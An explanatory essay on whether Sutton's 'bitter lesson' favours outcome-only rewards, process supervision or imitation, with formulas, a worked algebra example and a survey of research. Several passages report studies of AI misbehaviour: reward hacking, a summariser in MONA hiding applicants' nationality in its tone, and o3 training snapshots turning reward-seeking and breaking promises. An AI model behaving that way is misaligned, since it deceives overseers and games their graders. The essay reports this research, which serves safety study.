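# Does the bitter lesson favour outcome-only rewards or any method that scales with computation?

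## What does the bitter lesson say, and what kinds of training signal are in dispute?

The bitter lesson is Rich Sutton's thesis that general methods that exploit growing amounts of computation eventually beat methods into which researchers have built their own knowledge of a problem. He drew it from seventy years of artificial intelligence (AI) research in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay of about two pages with no equations or experiments. Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, known for his work in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores, or rewards.

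People now cite Sutton's essay in a dispute it does not raise, over whether developers should reward a system only for its final results, score the individual steps of its work, or train it to copy examples. Some conclude from the bitter lesson that rewarding only final results must win. Ought, a research organisation that favours scoring the steps, concedes in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* that the history of machine learning is "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning". *Ring-Zero* (2026), a paper on training a trillion-parameter language model, cites the lesson to argue against hand-designed rewards. The dispute matters for safety because Ought and others expect systems trained on results to become good at gaming whatever measure their developers use, possibly with catastrophic consequences.

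### The argument of the essay

Sutton explains the historical pattern by a generalised version of Moore's law, in which the cost per unit of computation keeps falling exponentially. A typical research project ends before computation gets much cheaper, so researchers work as if their computing budget were fixed. On a fixed budget, one of the few ways to improve a method is to add knowledge of the domain. Over a slightly longer period, vastly more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the others.

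The price of computation is still falling. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates that from 2023 to 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year, doubling every 1.7 years. At that rate, performance per dollar would rise a little over threefold during a three-year project and about fiftyfold in a decade. However, the gains were uneven, with almost none until mid-2024, and the estimate uses the chips' theoretical peak performance. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who wrote notes on the essay, expects Moore's law to weaken gradually over the coming decades, and the bitter lesson with it, but guesses that a further factor of a million may be left.

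Sutton bases the lesson on four observations from the history of computer chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers find it satisfying. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge may even hinder further progress. The breakthrough then comes from the opposite approach of scaling up computation through search and learning.

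Sutton argues that human knowledge gets in the way, which is a stronger claim than that it stops helping. His reasons are that time spent on one approach is taken from the other, that people become psychologically committed to their approach, and that human knowledge tends to complicate methods and make them harder to scale. The conflict he describes is a tendency in how people work, and he grants that the two approaches "need not run counter to each other".

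Search means trying many possibilities by machine, as a chess program does when it looks ahead through sequences of moves. Learning means adjusting a system using data or experience. Sutton singles out these two methods because they seem to him to scale without limit. Here, a scalable method is one whose results keep improving as computation grows, without a matching growth in human input. Sutton does not state the condition about human input, but his argument depends on it, because a method that needs more expert labour with every increase in computation gains much less from cheaper chips.

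He also argues that the contents of minds, such as our ideas of space, objects or symmetry, are endlessly complex, and that designers should stop looking for simple versions of them to put into machines. They should build in only "the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity". He wants agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

Sutton's essay does not compare one kind of reward with another, and the words "reward" and "reinforcement" do not occur in it. Sutton contrasts computation with researchers' knowledge of the domain, and Nielsen likewise reads him as warning against the temptation to build in expertise. "Learning" in the essay covers both a program that plays Go against itself and a speech recogniser trained on a huge collection of data. All the training signals in the present dispute are ways of learning, so the essay's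 wording alone does not rule any of them out. The essay also gives no timetable, and Nielsen complains that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. Even if Sutton is right, that leaves open what works best in the coming decade.

### Outcome rewards, process supervision and imitation

Suppose a language model solves mathematics problems in writing. The model is the policy, the part of a system that chooses the next action, which here is the next word. It receives a problem *x* and writes a solution *y* in steps 1 to *T*. One complete attempt is called a rollout.

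An outcome reward is a score for the final result alone: the answer is right, or the game is won. Training seeks the policy with the highest expected final reward:

maximise E[ R(x, y) ]

Here R is the score of the finished solution and E is the average over the solutions the policy produces. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) equivalently sets the reward to zero at every point except the last. Outcome-only reinforcement learning uses no other reward.

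Process supervision gives feedback on the individual steps. If step *t* earns a score *r*ₜ, the usual objective is the expected sum:

maximise E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ]

Imitation dispenses with scores. Someone supplies example solutions, and training raises the probability that the model gives to each next word of each example. The objective is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model finds the example less probable:

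minimise the average of − log π(y*ₜ | x, y*₁ … y*ₜ₋₁)

The starred *y* is the example, and π is the probability under the policy. The examples may come from people or from another model. If they come from another model, the procedure is called distillation and that model is called the teacher.

The lines between these kinds of training signal are less clear than the formulas suggest. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues class imitating worked solutions as a process-based method, because the examples contain the steps as well as the answer. They also point out that imitating only the examples that led to good results comes close to reinforcement learning on outcomes.

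*VeriGate* (2026) fairly describes the practical trade-off between the two kinds of reward. A check on the final answer is reliable, and it is hard to cheat if the verifier (the program or model that does the checking) is sound, but it gives no direct information about which steps helped. Step scores provide that information, but they usually come from a learned model, which may be biased and open to reward hacking (high scores obtained in ways the designers did not intend).

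### An eight-step solution with an error at step 5

Suppose a model has to solve 5(x − 2) − 3(x − 4) = 4(x + 1) − 12. The correct answer is x = 5. The model gets the first four steps right. At step 5 it should subtract 2x from both sides, but it adds 2x on the right instead. The later steps follow correctly from that wrong line.

| Step | Model's solution | Example solution | Outcome reward | Step score | Imitation penalty |
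|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5(x − 2) = 5x − 10 | same | none | 1 | 0.11 |
| 2 | −3(x − 4) = −3x + 12 | same | none | 1 | 0.11 |
| 3 | left side: 2x + 2 | same | none | 1 | 0.11 |
| 4 | right side: 4x − 8 | same | none | 1 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 2 = 6x − 8 | 2 = 2x − 8 | none | 0 | 1.61 |
| 6 | 10 = 6x | 10 = 2x | none | 0 | 0.11 |
| 7 | x = 10/6 | x = 10/2 | none | 0 | 0.11 |
| 8 | x = 5/3 | x = 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |

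The outcome reward for the wrong solution above is a single zero. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes how a training algorithm can use such a reward. The model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and the algorithm takes each solution's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. If half the group is right, the wrong solution gets (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. The algorithm applies that −1 to every word of the solution, so the four correct steps become less probable along with the faulty one. The method still works because the same correct steps also appear in solutions that end well and earn +1. Over many rollouts, the increases and decreases in the probability of steps 1 to 4 roughly cancel, while the error at step 5 keeps becoming less probable.

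The step scores total 4 out of 8 under the labelling convention of Uesato and colleagues, which the table follows. They asked annotators to find the first step with a major mistake, then counted all earlier steps as correct and that step and all later ones as incorrect. If a labeller checked only whether each step follows from the one before, steps 6 to 8 would pass and the total would be 7.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI study, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) stopped labelling at the first error, so steps 6 to 8 would get no label. They did this to make the comparison with outcome labels fair. On a wrong solution, an outcome label shows that there is a mistake somewhere, and their step labels add only its location. To rank whole solutions, they multiplied the estimated probabilities that each step is correct. A reward model that gave steps 1 to 4 a probability of 0.98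 each and step 5 a probability of 0.05 would rate this solution below 0.05, however good the last three steps looked. With a plain sum, later good steps could offset a bad one, and a model could raise its score by padding a solution with trivial correct steps.

Imitation never grades the model's own solution. The penalties in the table assume that the model gives the example's line a probability of 0.2 at step 5 and 0.9 at every other step. They add up to about 2.3, and more than two thirds of that comes from step 5, so most of the pressure to change is on the step the model gets wrong. At steps 6 to 8, the model predicts each line of the example from the lines before it, including the correct step 5, so it gets no practice in recovering from its own mistake.

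Two variations separate the signals further. If the model makes a second error at step 6, writing 10 = 2x and arriving at x = 5, the outcome reward is now 1 and training reinforces both errors, while the step scores still total 4. Uesato and colleagues print a real example, in which a model trained on final answers writes that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reaches the right number of face masks. If the model instead favours a different valid move at step 5, adding 8 to both sides first, its solution earns full marks for both outcome and steps. The imitation penalty at step 5 is still as high as before, because the example makes a different move.

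### When feedback arrives, who produces it, and whether it depends on later events

"Outcome versus process" covers at least three separate choices, and a good argument about one often doesn't apply to the others.

Feedback may arrive once at the end or after every step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, isolate this choice by treating the two signals as differing only in "temporal resolution". In their set-up every step has a true reward. A learner with process supervision sees the reward for each step, while a learner with outcome supervision sees only the total. Both try to maximise the expected total, so the timing affects how hard the best policy is to find but not which policy is best. Classifying signals by their timing can also mislead. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an outcome reward model is trained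 only on right and wrong final answers, yet it usually outputs a score at every word, estimating the chance that the answer will be right. A value function, which predicts partway through a task how much reward is still to come, likewise turns a final result into step-by-step guidance. Sutton's essay gives no reason to prefer late feedback to early feedback.

Training signals also differ in whether people or machines produce them. In 2023 this seemed to depend on whether the signal judged outcomes or steps. Lightman and colleagues could check final answers by machine but saw no simple way to automate the judging of steps, so they paid people to label 800,000 steps across 75,000 solutions. Sutton's argument applies most directly to this human labour, which does not get cheaper with better chips. But people can also judge outcomes, as they do when they say which of two finished answers they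 prefer, and machines can judge steps, as in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024).

The usual way to compute such step rewards automatically is to finish the solution many times from a given point and count how many completions reach the correct answer. In the algebra example, perhaps 70 of 100 completions from the end of step 4 reach x = 5, but only 4 of 100 from the end of step 5. The drop places the error in step 5 without a human having to read the solution. Instead of counting completions, Lightman and colleagues had a large reward model trained on the human labels judge each step in their smaller experiments, and they trained small reward models on those judgements.

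That difference leads to the choice that matters most for safety, which is whether the feedback depends on what happened afterwards. Ought's example is an adviser on business decisions. One could train it on the returns from its decisions, which favours actions that look good in hindsight, or on whether its actions look good in foresight to a human supervisor, possibly with the help of AI tools. Approval-based process supervision is the second kind, because a supervisor scores how good a step looks in advance and later events can't change the score. Step scores from completions are the first kind, even though they arrive at every step.

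*MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), tested whether this matters. A language model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and a decision was then made from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that knowing the nationality would raise the reward. They trained the summary step on its own score, with no credit from later rewards. When that score came from letting a frozen model make the decision and grading the result, the summariser learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. It did not learn to do this when a language-model rater scored the summary before any decision was made. Both kinds of feedback came from a machine and were given at the summary step, and they differed only in whether they depended on the outcome. This was one artificial two-step task, so it shows that the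 distinction can matter but not how often it does.

Later events can also affect a step's training signal through the objective, even when every step score is pure approval. If the objective sums step rewards, an early step gets credit or blame for the scores of the steps that follow it. *DeepSeekMath* does this in its process-supervised version. Suppose half the step scores in the group are 1, so that a correct step counts +1 and an incorrect one −1. Step 4 of the algebra solution is correct, but the later steps contribute −4, so its total is 1 − 4 = −3. Farquhar and colleagues drop the sum and train each step on its own approval score, which would leave step 4 at +1. Foresight then has to come from the supervisor's judgement of where a step is likely to lead.

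Here, Sutton's preference for AI that makes its own discoveries, rather than AI with ours built in, counts to some extent against process supervision. A supervisor who scores steps before the outcome is known can reward only those that look promising, so a step that nobody recognises as good earns nothing, even if it would have led to a good result.

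## How do people get from the essay to outcome rewards, and who disagrees?

In his essay, Sutton comes closest to objecting to supervising individual steps when he says he wants machines that make their own discoveries. People who cite the essay in support of outcome rewards mostly point instead to past cases in which a method with a lot of human guidance lost to one with less, and they think outcome rewards involve less guidance.

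### Appeals to the record of AI research

Ought cites computer vision and language processing, where end-to-end systems replaced early systems made of separate, structured parts. End-to-end training adjusts all the parts of a system together to improve one overall score. Ought accepts that the structured systems are now much worse and that nobody knows how to make them competitive on standard benchmarks.

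Ought also gives a reason to expect the same elsewhere. Suppose a developer builds a question-answering system from three parts: one turns a question into web searches, one picks out relevant passages, and one writes a summary. The developer can almost always improve the system's score on any one measure of answer quality by training the parts jointly on it. But each part then drifts away from its original job, and soon nobody can check the parts separately.

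However, Ought's term "outcomes" covers far more than outcome rewards. It includes any training against an overall measure of error, even ordinary training of a neural network to reduce its mistakes on a dataset. By that definition, an image classifier that learns from photographs labelled by people is outcome-based, and so is a language model that learns to predict human text. In vision and language, these methods beat systems that people had divided into parts by hand. Scoring a language model's final answer versus scoring its steps is a different comparison, because one network learns end to end either way and only the score differs.

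Ought also thought in 2022 that either process-based or outcome-based systems could win. It judged that process-based systems were still ahead, because most systems in use contained little machine learning. But it saw habits at DeepMind and OpenAI that favoured outcomes. Both had better tools for reinforcement learning on outcome measures than for collecting feedback on process, and their researchers tended to prefer outcome-based methods even where those worked worse.

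*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a more recent case from OpenAI, compares problem-solving strategies written by engineers with strategies a model learns. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train its o1 model to reason at length before answering. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest, OpenAI trained o1 further on code and added a hand-built procedure, calling the result o1-ioi. The procedure split each problem into subtasks and had the model write 10,000 programs per subtask. It then grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs.

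The later o3 model was trained with far more reinforcement learning and used no such procedure. It did not compete at the IOI, but OpenAI tested it afterwards on the same six problems. The engineers took 1,024 of its solutions to each problem and selected the 50 that had used the most computation. CodeForces, in the table, is a website that hosts programming contests and rates the competitors.

| System | Way of choosing solutions | CodeForces rating | IOI 2024 score, 50 submissions |
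|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | none on CodeForces, random on the IOI problems | 1807 | 156 |
| o1-ioi | full hand-built procedure | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | no hand-built procedure for coding | 2724 | 396 |

The hand-built procedure added about 400 points to the CodeForces rating, and o3's rating was about 500 points higher still without it. On the IOI problems, o3 scored above the contest's gold-medal threshold of about 360. It had also learned to check its own work. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a slow, simple program for the same problem and compared the outputs.

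This closely fits Sutton's pattern, since the engineers' knowledge helped at first and more computation then made it unnecessary. But that knowledge was a procedure for using a model that OpenAI had already trained by reinforcement learning. The comparison includes no model trained on step scores, so it can't show which kind of reward scales better.

Another argument from the bitter lesson compares earlier systems with later ones. AlphaGo learned first from expert human games of Go and beat the world's best players, and AlphaZero later beat AlphaGo after learning from self-play alone. Agents for the video game Minecraft learned from recordings of human players, until DreamerV3 obtained diamonds without any recordings. Theorem provers learned from human proofs, until AlphaProof used AlphaZero's methods to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Language models now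 learn first from human text and get reinforcement learning at the end, so on this view someone will eventually work out how to train them without the human text.

These pairs are less clean comparisons than they look. AlphaGo already combined imitation with self-play, so AlphaZero dropped a stage of training rather than replacing one kind with another. AlphaProof also started with human data. Sutton and his former student David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, write in their 2025 paper, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, that it first trained on about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more. AlphaZero also had two advantages that most tasks lack: a reward it could not obtain by cheating and an unlimited supply of games that were easy to generate.

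A more basic objection is that human examples make the search for good answers feasible. A model learns nothing from an outcome reward until it produces a successful answer. If it picked at random from 50,000 word fragments, it would produce a particular ten-fragment answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. By contrast, two Go programs that move at random still finish their game with a winner, so every game gives them a useful reward.

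*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) shows a milder form of the problem in models that have already learned from text. In its experiments, a key usually works, but switching to a hammer is sometimes better. When the switch made up 1 in 23 of the decisions in the training text, 9 of 10 runs with small groups of rollouts learned to switch, and reinforcement learning closed 83% of the gap to the best possible policy. When the switch was rarer, reinforcement learning kept rewarding the key, and the hammer's already low probability fell by between a quarter and a half. More computation can help by allowing more rollouts, but a model that starts from better examples needs far fewer of them.

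### The argument in numbered premises

Some readers get to reinforcement learning just by paraphrasing the essay. Matuschak's study notes on the essay, *Rich Sutton*, give reinforcement learning as the example of something that scales to enormous amounts of computation, where Sutton wrote of search and learning. The example is fair, but a reader who remembers only the example will think that Sutton favoured one kind of training signal over another.

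Spelled out, the argument for outcome rewards needs the following premises:

1. Computation will keep getting much cheaper. (In the essay.)
2. As it does, methods that scale with computation will beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. (In the essay.)
3. Process supervision and imitation are ways of building in human knowledge. (Not in the essay.)
4. Outcome rewards are not a way of building in human knowledge. (Not in the essay.)
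5. Outcome-only reinforcement learning keeps improving as computation grows, on the tasks that people care about. (Not in the essay, which says only that search and learning in general seem to scale.)
6. Therefore, outcome-only reinforcement learning will eventually beat process supervision and imitation.

The claim that process supervision builds in human knowledge is doubtful as it stands. Sutton objects to "building in how we think we think", meaning that researchers design the machine around their own theory of a problem. When an annotator marks step 5 of an algebra solution as wrong, the network still has to learn what correct steps have in common, because the annotator hasn't written a theory of algebra into the program.

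A better version of the premise would be that cheaper computation helps a method less if the method depends on people, either because it needs more human judgements as it grows or because it can't get better than its judges. Human approval of each step and imitation of human text both have this weakness. But step rewards that a machine computes from completions don't need a human judge at each step, so even this version covers only some kinds of process supervision.

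The claim that outcome rewards are free of human knowledge can also be challenged, because people choose the tasks and write the checks that determine the reward. Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion only covers pure methods in the long run. Developers can mix methods, and already do when they train a model on human text and then reward it for correct answers.

### The further step to catastrophic risk

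The argument about risk adds three more claims:

7. Developers who want highly capable AI, especially AI that can do AI research, will use whichever training works best, and so will train on outcomes. (Not in the essay.)
8. Training on outcomes produces systems that pursue goals, including goals their developers did not intend. (Not in the essay.)
9. Therefore, the most capable systems will probably be goal-directed in dangerous ways.

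The claim about developers' choices has a problem with timing. Developers choose what works for their next model, and Sutton thinks human knowledge always helps in the short term. If he is right, a company in a hurry has good reason to use human examples and step scores wherever they still help. The bitter lesson therefore supports the argument about risk only if methods that rely on human knowledge fall behind before the first dangerous systems are built.

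Sutton himself partly supports the claim about goals. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that having a goal is "the essence of intelligence", and that reward is what makes one action better than another. Silver and Sutton want agents that will take steps with no immediate benefit, or even some immediate harm, to succeed in the long term. A system that does this well across many situations behaves in a goal-directed way. But it may not think about its reward or want it, because a model can learn habits that score well without having any concept of reward.

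In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models think about what their grader, the process that scores their outputs, rewards. The researchers work at Apollo Research, which studies misaligned AI, and at OpenAI. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

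A later note by one of the team, *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A game-playing program that steers a boat in circles to collect points is reward hacking, but it isn't reward-seeking because it has no concept of reward. A coding model is reward-seeking if it decides not to fake its test results because a grader would probably notice, even though it behaves as intended.

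Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that optimises for its grader's approval behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions whenever grader and developers agree. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents in which grader and developers disagree. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other set reversed the preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. They used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt, which would have been simpler, because a capable model might have treated the stated preferences as false or recognised a test.

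They applied this to snapshots from an OpenAI training run for o3 that included no safety training. A late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents had described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% when they had described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier snapshot the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. In 14 coding tests involving harmless choices, such as the style of quotation marks, the later snapshots also sided more with the grader against users or developers. Their behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other.

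This is good evidence that reinforcement learning made one series of models more reward-seeking, but the same may not be true of all models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

The o3 results also provide little evidence about outcome rewards in particular, because Højmark and colleagues compared more reinforcement learning with less and did not include a model trained on approved steps. A supervisor that scores steps is also a grader, and a model could learn to aim for its approval. But the model would gain something different by doing so, because a step score given in advance does not reward it for anything that happens later.

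Højmark and colleagues suspect that reward-seeking grows because working out what the grader rewards helps in many different tasks. If a model trains in a hundred environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets reinforced about a hundredth as often as a habit that works in all of them. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking reasoning comes to dominate when training is diverse enough, even if such reasoning is very rare at the start. The diversity required rises roughly as a power of that initial rarity.

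Teun van der Weij and colleagues have since proposed a more general framework, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), for describing quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common. They aim to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address the root cause. If the variety of the training is one such pressure, as Højmark and colleagues and the toy model suggest, replacing outcome rewards with approved steps across the same wide range of tasks might not remove it.

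### Sutton on language models and synthetic data

In a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. He told Patel that they use massive computation and will scale with it "up to the limits of the Internet", but that they also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another case in which human knowledge helped only for a while.

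When one of the podcast's hosts contrasted scaling "with data" and scaling with computation, Sutton corrected "with data" to "with human input". He also said he has nothing against elaborate algorithms, provided they scale.

Patel asked why developers can't start from a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton replied that one could always start with human knowledge and add the scalable method later. He said nothing makes this bad in principle, but it has always turned out badly in practice. As in the essay, he blamed people's commitment to the human-knowledge approach, though he admitted he was speculating. His explanation gives a developer who can avoid that commitment no reason to discard a useful starting point.

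He also argues that, in principle, a model that only predicts text cannot have prior knowledge, because prior knowledge has to be about something that one can later check, and a model without a goal has no right answer to check against. But he concedes that mathematics is different, because a model can have the goal of finding a proof. His objection is therefore weakest for the tasks on which developers can most easily use outcome rewards.

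Since human text is running out, many companies train on synthetic data, which a program or another model generates. Sequoia Capital's Sonya Huang asked whether this counts as a general method that exploits computation. Sutton said no, and called it "a big mistake". Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder of Oak Lab, gave the main reason, that people have to decide what good synthetic data is. To build a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat, experts would first have to work out what data to generate. The drone could instead learn from its own flights. Sutton's own reason is that any program people write to generate data will describe a much smaller world than the real one.

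Huang objected that a developer can measure which dataset improves a model more, and that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed answered that large teams of engineers build and repair those simulators. He does not object to simulators that an agent learns for itself, because the agent can correct them from its own experience.

In reply, Javed concedes that synthetic data works but objects to the labour involved. The same objection applies to much outcome-based training, which also depends on human input if engineers have to write each new set of tasks and checks. Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, draws this conclusion on Sutton's behalf and calls the environments in which language models are now trained "human furnished playgrounds". On this reading, Sutton's later statements count against the premise that outcome rewards leave out human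 knowledge.

### Learning from experience is not the same as rewarding only outcomes

Sutton's strongest written support for outcome rewards is in his 2025 paper with Silver. They criticise rewards based on "human prejudgement", in which an expert judges an action without seeing its consequences. They think this usually caps performance, because the agent can't discover strategies that the expert fails to appreciate. They prefer grounded rewards, which come from the environment, such as exam results for a language tutor or measured carbon dioxide for an agent working on global warming.

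The 2019 essay lacks this argument against approval-based process supervision. But the argument applies to any judgement made before the consequences are known, whether of one step or of a finished piece of work. An expert who scores a complete cake recipe by reading it is still prejudging it, even though the score comes at the end. A human can give a grounded reward by eating the cake and saying whether it was tasty.

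Silver and Sutton also don't want a single fixed measure of success. In one design they sketch, a neural network chooses and combines signals from the environment to suit the user's goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction then helps correct the reward, so a small amount of human feedback guides a large amount of learning.

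Sutton also gives reward a smaller part in learning than the phrase "outcome-only" suggests. When Patel asked whether reward carries enough information for an agent to learn a job, Sutton replied, "We learn from all the data." His ideal agent has a policy, a way of perceiving its situation, a value function that gives it feedback along the way, and a model of what its actions will lead to. The agent learns the model by acting and seeing what happens, whether or not a reward follows.

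Patel estimates that a language model trained on outcome rewards learns about one bit per attempt, although the attempt may be tens of thousands of words or word fragments long. A single right-or-wrong score can carry at most one bit. An agent that also learned to predict what it observes would learn far more from the same attempt.

A system can therefore have outcome rewards without learning during use, or learn during use without outcome rewards. If a developer trains a model on final answers to a fixed set of mathematics problems and then freezes it, the model has had outcome rewards but learns nothing during use. Conversely, a health assistant could learn every night from its user's heart rate, years before anyone could tell whether the user's long-term health had improved. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, Sutton described learning during use as the key to true AI, according to the student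 newspaper The Tech (2026).

### Readings that give imitation a larger part

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts the bitter lesson but does not treat it as an argument against imitation. In Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said that a document he wrote in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", makes basically the same claim as Sutton's essay. It lists seven things that matter, including raw computation, the quantity and quality of data, the length of training, and an objective that can keep scaling. Text prediction and reinforcement learning towards a goal are both such objectives. Under reinforcement learning, he includes both checkable rewards, as in mathematics and code, and more subjective ones, as in training on human preferences.

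Amodei says reinforcement learning now shows the same steady gains as text prediction did. On a wide variety of tasks, he says, performance rises linearly with the logarithm of training time, so each doubling of training time adds about the same amount. He gave no figures, and he runs a company that sells such models, but he can also see results that outsiders can't. His remaining doubt is about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, although he says he already sees skills carry over to them from verifiable tasks. If he is right, it makes sense for developers to scale up both imitation and reinforcement learning rather than choose between them.

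Anna Rogers, a researcher in natural language processing, thinks the success of language models may count against the lesson. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026), she points out that Sutton warns against researchers building their own knowledge into systems, which leaves a loophole for human knowledge in the training data. A chess or Go program can generate as much data as it likes by playing, but someone has to write a text before a language model can learn from it. She thinks synthetic text still depends on people, because the model that generates it learned from human writing.

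Rogers also compares developers' current practice of selecting training data to raise scores on particular benchmarks to the older practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand. She cites OpenAI's exclusive access to data from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, though she adds that Google's Gemini 3 reportedly did better on it later without such access. Her conclusion applies only to fields in which human knowledge is a large part of what the system has to model, and not to physics or abstract logic, where the world or a proof checker can supply the answer.

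Rogers's point creates a dilemma for the argument from the bitter lesson to outcome rewards. If text prediction does not count as building in human knowledge, the lesson gives no reason to expect imitation to lose. If it does count, some of the most successful AI systems so far owe their success to human knowledge. Sutton can reply that this success is temporary, since in the pattern he describes, human knowledge always helps at first. That reply is consistent, but it means that the present success of language models can't count against him, and that the models will have to plateau before their record counts in his favour.

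Patel denies that imitation and reinforcement learning are separate categories. He describes imitation as reinforcement learning with very short episodes, in which the model guesses the next word and gets a reward according to how well it guessed. The comparison is mathematically sound up to a point. Suppose a model gives probability *p* to the correct next word and gets a reward of 1 for producing it and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is then *p*. Reinforcement learning changes the model in the direction that raises *p* fastest, and imitation in the direction that raises log *p* fastest:

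∇p = p × ∇ log p

Imitation and reinforcement learning push the model in the same direction, but on average the push from reinforcement learning is only *p* times as strong, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct word. If *p* is one in a thousand, the push is a thousand times weaker, because the model hardly ever tries the correct word. Imitation doesn't depend on the model trying it, so it is especially useful at the start, when a model does few things right.

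Sutton rejects the comparison for a different reason. He told Patel that the next word in a text is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response. The formula does not resolve that objection, because it takes the correct word as given, regardless of where it came from.

Patel answers that an imitator can still be a good starting point for learning from the world. He compares human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but which people needed to get from water wheels to solar panels. Language models trained first on text and then with reinforcement learning have won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and nobody yet knows how to train a model to do that from scratch. AlphaGo was superhuman even though it started by learning from human games. Patel accepts that AlphaZero was better, but notes that it also used much more computation. He expects language models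 to reach human-level general intelligence first and then build systems that follow Sutton's vision.

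## What training signals did Sutton's own examples use?

Of the winning systems in the four histories behind Sutton's essay, only the Go programs learned from outcome rewards, and even they learned from more than the final score. The 1997 chess program hardly learned at all, and the speech and vision systems learned from labelled examples, so the histories don't show that outcome rewards win.

### Chess: search with a hand-made evaluation function

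Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on massive search. With 480 purpose-built chess chips, it examined an average of 126 million positions per second in the longer searches of the match (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001, *Deep Blue*). In three minutes it could search every sequence of about 12 moves, counting each side's moves separately, and it followed some forcing sequences further.

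A chess program can seldom search to the end of the game, so it needs an evaluation function, a formula that scores the positions where the search stops. Deep Blue's formula added up the values of about 8,000 features. A rook's value, for example, depended on whether an enemy pawn stood on the same file, which pieces protected that pawn, and how close the file was to the centre. The engineers designed and tuned most of this by hand. Campbell and colleagues mention two exceptions, both automated tools. One picked out features whose exact weights seemed to make little difference, so that the engineers could examine them. The other tuned the weights for the pawns that shelter a king, and its results showed that the hand-set values were too low. Grandmasters also prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions, and beyond the book the program favoured grandmaster moves from a database of 700,000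 games.

Deep Blue's strength therefore owed little to any of the training signals in dispute, and Sutton notes that learning "did not play a big role" in it. Deep Blue's history also fits his contrast between search and human knowledge less neatly than he suggests. After Kasparov beat an earlier version in 1996, the team more than doubled the number of chips for the rematch, but they thought the search was already good enough and spent the vast majority of their time on the evaluation function.

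### Speech and vision: labelled examples

In speech recognition, Sutton credits two waves of statistical methods. The first used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of hidden states. Each state is roughly part of a sound and tends to produce certain acoustic measurements. Developers fit such a model by adjusting it until it gives recordings of known utterances a high probability. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, call the algorithm for doing this the biggest single advance in the field.

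The second wave was deep learning. The networks that Hinton and colleagues describe first learned to model the structure of sound without labels. They then learned to predict the hidden state for each short stretch of a recording. The penalty in this second stage was cross-entropy, as in the formula for imitation, and every stretch had its own right answer.

An older recognition system supplied those answers through forced alignment, which uses a transcript of the recording, normally made by a human, to work out where each sound falls. This is close to distillation, with the older system as the teacher. The new networks still outperformed the older kind of system, on some tasks by a large margin.

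The speech case still fits Sutton's account of computation. Researchers had some success with small neural networks two decades earlier, but neither the hardware nor the learning algorithms of the time could handle networks with many layers and large amounts of data. More computation and better algorithms later made such networks practical, and their training used no outcome reward.

Sutton names no particular computer vision system. He says modern networks build in only convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector all over an image, and certain kinds of invariance. The best-known networks of this type learned from photographs that people had labelled with the names of the objects in them. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues cite two of these networks among systems "trained to replicate the decisions of human experts".

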